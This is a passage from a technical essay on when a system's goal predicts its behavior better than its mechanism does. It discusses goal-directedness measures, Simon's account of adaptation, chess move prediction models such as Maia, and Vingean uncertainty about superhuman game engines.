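In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram (2024) gave automata something like a goal by selecting them for a long but finite life. He used three colors, so each rule table had 26 entries that could change, and he grew every pattern from a single colored cell. He started with a rule under which everything dies immediately, then changed one randomly chosen entry at a time. He kept the change if the pattern lasted at least as long as before, and rejected it if the pattern died sooner or never died. Almost every run made progress, often after long stretches without any, and some reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps.

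The successful rules used visibly different mechanisms, and some are hard to explain at all. Wolfram also tried all roughly two billion rules in a family of two-color automata. One pattern lasts 151 steps and looks as if someone had designed it to last. Another looks random for 308 steps and then dies out. There may be no better explanation of why it stops at step 308 than a printout of every step.

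Someone who knows how Wolfram selected his rules can predict that the final pattern will die out and that it will last at least as long as the patterns before it, but not whether it will last 51 steps or 723. Selection narrowed the possible results, but it left a much larger set than the miner's. Selection can also miss good options. In a smaller family of rules with 77 distinct finite-lived patterns, it could never reach two of them because every route from the starting rule included a change it would reject.

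An observer who knows the goal can make the prediction without running the rule again, because Wolfram's computer had already run every candidate before accepting it. The prediction therefore covers only the conditions used in those runs. A rule selected for how it grows from a single colored cell might do anything from a different starting row.

Later that year, Wolfram turned to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He began by admitting that nobody really knows, at a fundamental level, why they work. According to his publisher, Wolfram Media, he concluded that machine learning relies on the natural complexity of simple programs rather than on carefully engineered structures. If so, a trained network might do its job by steps that no one can summarize, even though people know exactly which score its training rewarded. Minimal models can't settle whether large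 networks are like this.

### What the objective ignores

A goal lets us predict what it constrains, but not necessarily anything else. Two miners that need the same 20 zero bits will make about the same number of tries on average, and we can calculate that number from the goal. Their electricity bills also depend on the mechanism, because machines can differ in how much energy they use per try. Wolfram selected rules only by lifetime, and he found sets of rules with equal lifetimes whose patterns had quite different shapes.

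Some side effects do come with meeting an objective. In the two-color family, every pattern that died out after more than 100 steps was complicated, so selecting these automata for such a lifetime also selects for complicated patterns. Wolfram calls this computational necessity, but he learned it by running all two billion rules and could not have deduced it from the objective.

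## Measuring whether a goal predicts behavior better than a mechanism

Every behavior fits some goal. Suppose a wind-up toy crosses a table, hits a cup and falls over. If making exactly those movements has a utility of 1 and doing anything else has a utility of 0, the toy has behaved perfectly. This is the triviality problem, which Dennett's lectern also illustrated.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that, for any policy that never acts at random, some combination of a goal and an imagined environment makes that policy the only optimal one. For instance, the first departure from the policy in the imagined environment could make success impossible. We therefore learn almost nothing about a system from knowing that its behavior is optimal for some goal.

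A useful test therefore has to penalize some goals more than others, or exclude some. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions both options. One is to penalize complex utility functions. Under this penalty, the toy's utility function has no advantage over a list of its movements, because it is just as long. The other is to restrict what a utility function can refer to, for example by letting it depend on where the toy ends up but not on how it moves.

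### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a contest between two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's output directly, as a function of what the system has received and done so far. An agent description gives a utility function and assumes that the system takes the best action for it, apart from occasional errors. Each kind starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

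P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

Both probabilities on the right are averages over many descriptions. In the most general version, a device whose description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight. Utility functions can be weighted the same way, in which case a goal that merely lists the toy's movements gets a lower weight the longer the list is.

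A falling stone counts as a device because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as an agent even though it can choose a move without search. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

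The general version has trouble separating agents from devices, because a device description can contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most a fixed length, roughly that of the planner. One could also penalize device descriptions for computing time, but agent descriptions would incur no penalty for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. That correction seems arbitrary, and a different one could change the classification in a close case.

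Their experiments used a much simpler version, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device can react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, so there are 24 possible situations and about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possible rule tables. An agent has one of only four possible goals, each corresponding to a balloon. It takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε.

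The score for each description is its negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed moves. Lower is better. The score is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits, and is also the length of the message needed to send the moves using that description. This is again Dennett's test for a real pattern. Guessing among four directions gives a score of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per move.

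| Path of the triangle | Guessing | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 34.7 | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | – | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 91.5 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing goal in mid-route | – | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 138.6 | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the circling triangle, the agent description is worse than guessing because the triangle's path is unrelated to any of the balloons. The device description does well because the triangle always responds to the same situation in the same way. If it does so *n* times, the device score for that situation is ln[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6]. For six responses, that is about 4.4 nats, against 8.3 for guessing. A tight circle of four moves would involve four such situations, for a total device score of about 18 nats.

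On the direct route, the two scores differ by 6.85 nats, so the odds in favor of an agent are e^6.85, or roughly 940 to 1. The 66-step route is almost twice as long as necessary, but it favors an agent even more strongly, by 11.49 nats. This is because the balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that only reacted to the next cell would have been unlikely to get there. So a system's goal can help predict its behavior even if the system isn't near-optimal.

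To describe the triangle that changed goals as an agent, Orseau and colleagues had to let the inferred goal change too. With only one goal for the whole route, the agent description scored 92.14, much worse than the device description (lower is better). When they allowed the goal to change at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), the score fell to 30.30. Each change adds about ln(*t* + 1) + ln 4 nats to the score. At step 20 that is 4.4 nats, about as much as guessing three moves, so a new goal has to predict several moves before it improves the score.

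On the random path, both descriptions predicted slightly worse than guessing. The device description still received a probability of 0.92, because the comparison must favor one description even when neither captures a pattern. Reporting only the probability would hide that neither description beat guessing.

The results also depend on which descriptions are compared. If the triangle had circled in order to guard a spot, it would still have been classified as a device, because guarding a spot wasn't one of the four goals. A device description that included a map of the grid might have predicted the direct route much better. The experiments show that a goal can predict behavior better than simple reactive rules, but not that it can predict better than a full account of the mechanism. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is relative to the observer and subtitle their paper "A Relative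 Definition of Agency".

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a mechanism's predictions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function.

That requires a model of how an imperfect optimizer behaves. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, since this adds the fewest assumptions. For a single decision, its probability of choosing option *d* in situation *s* is

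P(*d* | *s*) = e^(β × EU(*d*, *s*)) / Σ e^(β × EU(*d*′, *s*)),

where EU is expected utility and the sum runs over all the options *d*′. The number β, called the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the choice depends on utility. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. The measure uses whichever β predicts the system's actual behavior best.

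In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. It sees the cheese and moves toward it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The model gives a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^(−β)) to moving toward the cheese. Setting this to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

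0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50,

and for guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that picks a side at random scores 0.

Doubling the utilities to +2 and −2 doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. If β were fixed at 1, the mouse that always gets the cheese would score higher after the doubling, even though its behavior is the same. A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese so often is equally unlikely to be an accident, but they note that one could attach a minus sign to such scores.

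The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options. For example, twenty choices among four directions allow a score of up to 20 × ln 4, or 27.7 nats. Comparing raw scores across tasks can therefore mislead, because a higher score on a longer task may mean only that there was more behavior to observe.

If nobody knows the utility function, the measure takes the highest score within a class of candidates. An observer who suspects only that the mouse's goal involves the cheese has effectively three candidates to try: the mouse likes getting cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care. The candidates can't refer to the system's own actions, because then every policy that never acts at random would get the maximum score. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would reveal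 little.

The measure does not reliably distinguish final goals from steps toward them. If a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, then the system scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence that the system has a goal without waiting a week, but it is harder to tell which goal the system has.

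#### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than its move would have taken it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

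The first experiment mixed random moves into an otherwise optimal policy. With 10% random moves, the score for the environment's own reward function was 2.4. It fell to 0.20 at 50% and to nearly zero from 70% on. For the best-fitting utility function over positions found by a small neural network, the scores at the same levels were 26.1, 2.9 and about 0.1. The decline makes sense, since mostly random behavior doesn't serve any goal well.

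A perfectly optimal policy scored 37.8 in the second experiment, so a small share of random moves seems to lower the known-reward score drastically. This is probably because the model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, while a random move is just as likely beside the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues' agents make all mistakes with the same probability, so the two measures could give different results for a system that is usually competent but occasionally careless, even if both start from the same goal.

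The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four. The scores of the optimal policies for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by saying that more policies do well on an easy task, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. The relation isn't strict, since the score rose slightly between three squares and four.

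The neural network's scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true one did. An observer who trusted the best fit would have concluded that the agent's goal was narrower than it really was. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. With a single goal square, the network scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. A perfect search through a wide enough class of utility functions would have scored at least 37.8.

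#### What the measure needs

Calculating a score requires running different policies in the system's environment, so recordings of past behavior aren't enough. MacDermott and colleagues also expect the calculation to become impractical when the environment has many variables, and their experiments were small enough to run on a laptop.

The choice of variables can distort the result in either direction. Any system looks goal-directed if the variables include its own actions, and even a strong optimizer can score low if they leave out what it optimizes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

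A score also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different parts of the environment and get completely different scores. A utility function that predicted behavior well may stop doing so under distribution shift because it was only correlated with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish such a utility function from the real goal, but they leave this for future work.

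### Consistency instead of prediction

Two other formal treatments give criteria for whether a goal is consistent with a system's behavior, rather than measuring how well the goal predicts that behavior. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, an observer attributes to the system both a goal and a belief about which environment it is in. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment, which doesn't have to be the real one.

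Suppose a system's goal is to succeed at least once, and further successes add nothing. There is a 0.9 chance that it has already succeeded and entered room X, and a 0.1 chance that it has failed and entered room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y, so the system should choose B. It then behaves as if it were sure of being in Y, although X is nine times as likely. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its behavior without considering its goal would get them badly wrong.

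McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't rank permissible attributions, so the trivial one, that the system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does, is as permissible as any other. They describe their theorem as a challenge for approaches like Orseau and colleagues', since having a goal in this weak sense can't distinguish agents from other systems. Penalizing longer goals seems to meet that challenge, because it distinguishes systems by how short their goals are.

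Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of its environment.) Their test has two parts:

1. One must be able to read each internal state as a set of probabilities about hidden facts, such that every new input changes those probabilities as Bayes' rule requires.
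2. The system's output must always be the best action given those probabilities and some goal.

One example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. If we read the number as the probability that a hidden variable has a certain value, the machine passes both parts of the test for a known decision problem. It would pass even if no such variable existed in its surroundings, because the test requires its beliefs to be consistent but not true.

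This is a stricter requirement than predicting behavior well. The updating has to be exact, so a system that only approximates Bayes' rule doesn't meet the definition. The observer also has to know how the internal states change, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. Someone who explains a system by its goal because its mechanism is too complicated to study therefore can't use this test.

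### Whether such a measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first vary the mouse example. In a grid without cheese, no strategy for getting cheese beats wandering at random, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Maximum entropy goal-directedness is then zero if only ending up in the hole counts, but it may be nonzero if the route counts too.

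These cases don't seem very damaging. A mouse may well want cheese in a grid that has none, but its movements there provide no evidence of that, so zero is the right score. Rajcic and Søgaard also worry about confusing a lack of desire with a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing a system's performance with what its measured capabilities allow, so a weak system can get the top score if it makes full use of the capabilities it has.

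Their point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to keep it from someone else. With one piece of cheese in the grid, all these goals predict the same moves. An experimenter can distinguish some of them by offering the mouse a choice, but there will always be finer distinctions to test.

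When there are two mice, the optimal policy for each depends on the other's policy. For example, if mouse B sees mouse A walk away from the cheese, B has to work out whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Measures built for a single agent don't account for this dependence, and methods that do need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

Rajcic and Søgaard couldn't identify goals by looking inside the system either. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the classifier may have been at fault. They conclude that a score describes how well a modeling framework fits a system, rather than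 a property of the system itself.

The best reply is to accept much of this and make the framework explicit. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something is an agent depends on four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. Once people agree on such choices, the answer no longer depends on personal preference. For example, anyone who uses MacDermott and colleagues' variables and utilities will calculate 0.19 for the mouse.

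Like speed, goal-directedness can be useful to measure even if it depends on a frame of reference. But physicists have rules for converting speeds between frames, and there is no general rule for converting scores of goal-directedness. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects the frame-dependent view because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. That dependence is a serious problem for someone who wants to know whether a system is really an agent. It matters less for explanation by objective, which only requires that the goal predict behavior better than the alternatives under stated conditions.

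The same reply partly answers the problem about detail. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that several attributions may give the same predictions in every situation we care about. This limits how specific an attribution can be, but doesn't make it meaningless. "The mouse is after the cheese" predicts well where the mouse will go, even if nobody can say whether it would have gone after cream cheese too. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as people state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

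Showing that a system has one particular goal and no other is much harder. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioral experiments can do this in principle, but only under strong assumptions, such as perfectly optimal behavior, that are unlikely to hold for language model agents.

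## Why near-optimal behavior hides the mechanism

The closer a system comes to the best possible behavior, the better its goal predicts what it will do, and the less its behavior reveals about how it works. Simon made this case in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He distinguished a thing's inner environment (its substance and organization) from its outer environment (the surroundings in which it operates). If a thing is well adapted, he argued, its goal and outer environment largely determine what it does, so an observer can predict its behavior while knowing very little about its inner environment.

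One of his examples was a device that counts to 1,000. It could be a wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc, or ten electrical switches connected to represent binary numbers. Someone who sends either device 700 pulses and reads off 700 learns that it counts, but not whether there is a wheel inside. However, the wheel has 1,080 notches, while ten switches have only 1,024 settings. After 1,050 pulses, the wheel is still right, but ordinary binary switches have restarted from zero and show 26.

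Simon wrote that the inner system's properties "show through" when it meets its objectives only approximately. A bridge in normal use is just a level surface for vehicles, and people learn about its materials only when they overload it. Even then, they learn mainly about whatever limited its performance. The reading of 26 suggests ten two-way switches, but doesn't show whether they are relays or transistors.

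### The argument in steps

1. Many different mechanisms could achieve the objective.
2. Design, selection or training removes the ones that achieve it badly.
3. Where success depends strongly on which action a system takes, the remaining mechanisms take the same actions.
4. So, in those situations, an observer can predict the behavior without knowing the mechanism, and can't work out the mechanism from the behavior.

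The first premise is clearly true of counters and clocks, but some tasks constrain the mechanism more. Many tools could serve as what Simon calls "means for scratching diamonds", but they all need a material that is hard enough, so anyone who sees a tool scratch a diamond can infer that the tool contains something very hard. In general, an observer can infer from success whatever properties all the successful mechanisms share, but not which of those mechanisms is at work.

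The second premise depends on how thorough the removal is. Natural selection, for example, is sometimes too weak to eliminate a slightly inferior variant.

We can make the third premise exact. Suppose that in some set of situations, every action except the best one results in a loss of at least Δ. A system whose average loss over those situations is at most ε can then choose a worse action in at most a fraction ε/Δ of them. Otherwise, its average loss would be greater than ε.

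Suppose a chess player gives up an average of one percentage point of winning chances per move. In positions where every alternative to the best move loses at least 20 points, the player must find the best move at least 95% of the time, and two such players must agree at least 90% of the time. If the alternatives lose only two points, each player might miss the best move half the time. If they lose one point or less, the average loss doesn't limit which move the player chooses. Near-optimal behavior therefore hides a mechanism only when the system's losses are small compared with what is at stake in the particular choice.

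### When many actions are equally good

Some objectives have a flat optimum, meaning that many different actions score equally or almost equally well. The more such actions there are, the less the objective helps predict which one the system will take. For example, identifying one of 32 equally likely moves takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. If the objective narrows the choice to two acceptable moves, it supplies 4 of those bits and 1 remains. If it narrows the choice to 16, it supplies only 1 bit and 4 remain.

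Over 40 such moves, the goal leaves 40 bits unexplained in the first case and 160 in the second. Those choices must depend on something else, such as habit, chance or the order in which a program lists its moves. Two players who picked at random from the acceptable moves would agree half the time in the first case and one time in 16 in the second, even though neither made a mistake. A flat optimum therefore hides much less of the mechanism than a sharp one, because an observer can look for patterns in how a system chooses between equally good actions.

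Chess engines seem to have such patterns. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) ran several engines, including Stockfish and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, on positions from human games played on the website Lichess. The strongest versions of Stockfish and Leela they tested chose the same move in only 47% of positions, whereas Stockfish searching to a depth of 15 half-moves agreed with Stockfish at depth 11 in 69%.

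The results give the third premise only mixed support. Stockfish at depth 15 agreed with a very weak version of Leela 23% of the time, and this rose steadily to 47% for the strongest version. But Stockfish at depth 1, which plays far worse, also agreed with the strongest Leela 47% of the time. Agreement therefore increased with Leela's strength but not with Stockfish's. Flat optima probably account for much of the disagreement, since a player who is winning easily often has many good moves. Some of it must also come from mistakes, because neither engine was perfect.

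### Limits that the observer has to know

An observer can also misjudge which actions are available. Simon described a planing machine whose motor has to reverse whenever the moving bed reaches the end of its travel. The distance between two lugs on the bed determines when the motor reverses, so an observer can predict the reversals from that distance without studying the motor. But if someone sets the lugs very close together, the task may require the motor to reverse faster than it can. The observer could not predict this from the goal and the position of the lugs. Explaining a system by its objective requires a list of the available options, and sometimes only the mechanism determines what belongs on that list.

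One reply is to treat the limits as part of the environment. In his account of the textbook business firm, Simon drew the line between inner and outer environment at the skin of the entrepreneur, which puts the factory outside. The entrepreneur may then be making the best possible use of a slow factory. This is reasonable, but someone still has to find out how slow the factory is. Often a few numbers are enough, such as the motor's shortest reversal time, which an observer can measure without taking the motor apart.

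The risk is that an observer will add a new limit on what the system can do after every failed prediction. Any behavior is optimal for a system that could not have done anything else. The observer should therefore establish the system's limits before making a prediction, or at least test them separately afterwards.

### When the observer can't find the best action

Even if only one action is optimal, the observer may not know which it is. Simon pointed out that game-playing and theorem-proving programs work on problems so large that people know too little about them to predict how well the programs will do. Researchers had to run the programs to find out.

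Sometimes an observer can predict a system's behavior by consulting another system with the same goal. To predict what a ship's chronometer will show, one can look at any other accurate clock, because only one reading is correct. This works less well for predicting a chess engine's next move, as the 47% agreement shows.

An observer who can't find the best action also has trouble learning about the mechanism. Simon argued that mistakes reveal the mechanism, but this observer can't tell whether a strange action is a mistake or a good one that they don't understand.

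### Human chess players

Human chess players want to win but play far from optimally, so their limits should show in their moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested this by measuring how often a program chose the move a person had played. They used nine sets of games, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first ten half-moves, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

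Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth and the players' strength, and Leela matched as many as 46%. A random choice among 32 moves would match about 3%, so the aim of winning explains a good deal about how even amateurs play.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a program that uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns to predict human moves instead of winning ones. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating band. Maia matched between 46% and 52.9% of moves, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. People at a given level therefore share habits, including bad ones, that one could not predict from the aim of winning.

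Weakening an engine did not reproduce these habits. Even the shallowest versions of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones. A shallow engine misses whatever lies beyond its search depth, and people evidently make other kinds of mistakes. Searching ahead is essential to Leela's strength, but letting Maia do it made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

If the argument about near-optimal behavior is right, Maia's advantage over the engines should shrink as players get better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) trained a single model for all skill levels, and its results fit that prediction.

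| Players | Stockfish, depth 15 | Strongest Leela | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Master | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

Maia-2 predicts players' moves better than Stockfish does, by 14.9 points in the lowest skill group and 9.3 in the highest. Assuming that players aim to win predicts stronger players' moves more accurately than weaker players', so modeling human habits adds less for the stronger players.

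The newest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of moves according to *Chessformer* (2026), though on a different set of games. *Matilda* (2026) compares Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same moves. For players rated 2500 to 2800, Maia-3 matched 61.2% of moves and Maia-2 matched 52.0%, so the weaker results for masters in earlier versions came partly from the models. Maia-3 was less accurate for players rated 900 to 1200, at 52.1%, but its accuracy also fell to 58.0% above 2800, so better players are not always easier to predict.

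All the Maia and Leela models that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested matched human moves more often when the best move was much better than the second best. The third premise implies this, although many of these moves are also obvious, such as recapturing a piece.

The other finding is about time pressure, which is the chess equivalent of overloading a bridge. A player who could calculate instantly would play much the same moves with ten seconds left as with ten minutes. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model that takes the players' clock times into account. The model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points when time was critically short. That comparison is not quite fair, because Maia-3's training left out most positions where players were short of time. But shuffling the new model's clock inputs removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points,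 so most of the advantage came from the information about how little time the player had.

These models show that human choices in chess contain patterns beyond the aim of winning, but they don't explain how people think about the game. The patterns could still come from almost any mechanism.

### Degrees of optimality in neural data

Neuroscientists often compare a neuron's measured properties with the ones that would be best for some task, such as transmitting information. The measurements rarely match the optimum exactly, so a yes-or-no test of optimality is not much use. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, proposed a test for degrees of optimality instead. Before looking at the data, they give each possible setting θ of the system's parameters a probability proportional to

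e^(β × U(θ)),

where U(θ) is how well that setting performs the task. The number β plays much the same role as in scores of goal-directedness, except that it applies to a system's settings rather than its actions. The data can then indicate which value of β is most plausible.

The formula also accounts for flat optima. Suppose a neuron has three possible settings, with utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. At β = 10, their probabilities are about 73%, 27% and almost zero. With the theory, we can firmly rule out the bad setting, but we need measurements to decide between the two good ones.

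### What competent behavior does reveal

A tool that can scratch diamond must contain something hard. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a similar requirement applies to systems that can achieve many goals. If an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines a model of its environment, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

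The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other state. In a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent is given goals made up of steps to complete in order, and a goal's depth is its number of steps. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ for goals up to depth *n* if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

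The proof works by offering the agent choices. Imagine a robot with a lever that releases a ball 30% of the time. The robot can meet its goal in either of two ways:

- press a green button, then pull the lever 100 times and get at most *k* balls
- press a red button, then pull the lever 100 times and get more than *k* balls.

The robot's first press shows which way it has chosen. For small *k*, a perfect robot presses red, because it will probably get more than *k* balls in 100 pulls. It switches to green at *k* = 30, the median number of balls. An observer can raise *k* one step at a time until the robot switches, then estimate the probability that a pull gives a ball as (30 − 0.5)/100, or 29.5%. The observer never has to pull the lever or look inside the robot. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole model.

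An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by very much. If the true probability is *p*, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

A hundred pulls correspond to a goal depth of 201. With *p* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/180), so the estimate is within about 4.8 percentage points of the truth. With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound rises to 14.5 points. An agent that fails this often can still reveal a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. If it had the same failure rate on goals of depth 20,001, the bound would fall to about 1.4 points.

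For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If the lever released a ball only once in 1,000 pulls, the bound for the first robot would be 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the probability of a release. The robot could be as competent as the theorem requires without distinguishing this lever from one that never releases a ball.

The theorem is consistent with Simon's view, even though it draws a conclusion about the inside of an agent from its success. The model describes the outer environment, so an observer can infer from it what information the agent's mechanism must contain, but not in what form. Richens and colleagues point out that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with the same policy would give the same estimates.

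Richens and colleagues also proved a contrary result for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action for its next step, its policy puts no limit on what the probabilities could be, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is. If all the actions are equally likely to work, the optimum is completely flat. Every choice is optimal, so the agent could make the same choices whether the chance of success is 1% or 99%. The robot's choices were more informative because the observer could compare the lever with a known number of successes.

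Richens and colleagues trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked fairly well. However, these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiments therefore show that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, but they don't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

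## Explaining a superhuman game engine's move by the aim of winning

When a chess engine is much stronger than the person watching it, knowing that it aims to win helps that person predict the result far more than the next move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, called this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character and found that he couldn't. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online encyclopedia, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The argument runs:

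1. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue makes could play as well as Deep Blue, by making those moves.
2. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.
3. The stronger an engine is, the more reliably it beats a given opponent.
4. So as engines get stronger, their moves become harder for that person to predict, while the result becomes easier.

The first two steps are sound, but they only rule out predicting *every* move. Suppose a club player has a 95% chance of predicting each move. The chance of getting 40 in a row right is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and a single unpredicted move can decide a game. Up to a point, programs that predict human moves do better on strong players than on weak ones, so it doesn't follow that moves get steadily harder to predict as players improve. The moves the club player can't predict are the good ones they would never have found.

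A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a patient person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but this person could also play as well as Deep Blue by copying the resulting moves, so it is still the case that anyone who can predict Deep Blue's moves can play as well as it does. The principle concerns what people can predict without a machine's help, and when a process has no shortcut, they can predict its result only by working through the program.

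The third step depends on evidence that the argument doesn't supply. Chess players' Elo ratings summarize their past results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 800 points gives 99%. If two engines have the same rating, the formula gives 50% however strong they both are, and knowing that each aims to win doesn't help anyone pick the winner. So the result becomes predictable because of the gap in strength, and people learn about the gap from earlier games.

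### What a surprising move shows

Arbital's article shows why such evidence is needed by imagining a player called RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. These expectations can differ only because the observer can't calculate where all those moves would lead.

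When Deep Blue surprises an observer with a move that looks poor, the observer should conclude that the move is probably better than it looks, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just poor.

The odds that a bad-looking move is good depend heavily on the player's record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong engine makes a good move that looks bad in 1 position out of 100 and blunders in 1 out of 10,000. When it makes a move that looks bad, the odds are 100 to 1 that the move is good. If a beginner finds such good moves in 1 position out of 1,000 and blunders in 1 out of 10, the odds are 100 to 1 that the move is a blunder, even if it is the same move in the same position.

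The best-known real example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) cites an estimate by AlphaGo's developers that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. People now regard it as an exceptionally strong move.

### Why not a blunder, and why not the second-best move?

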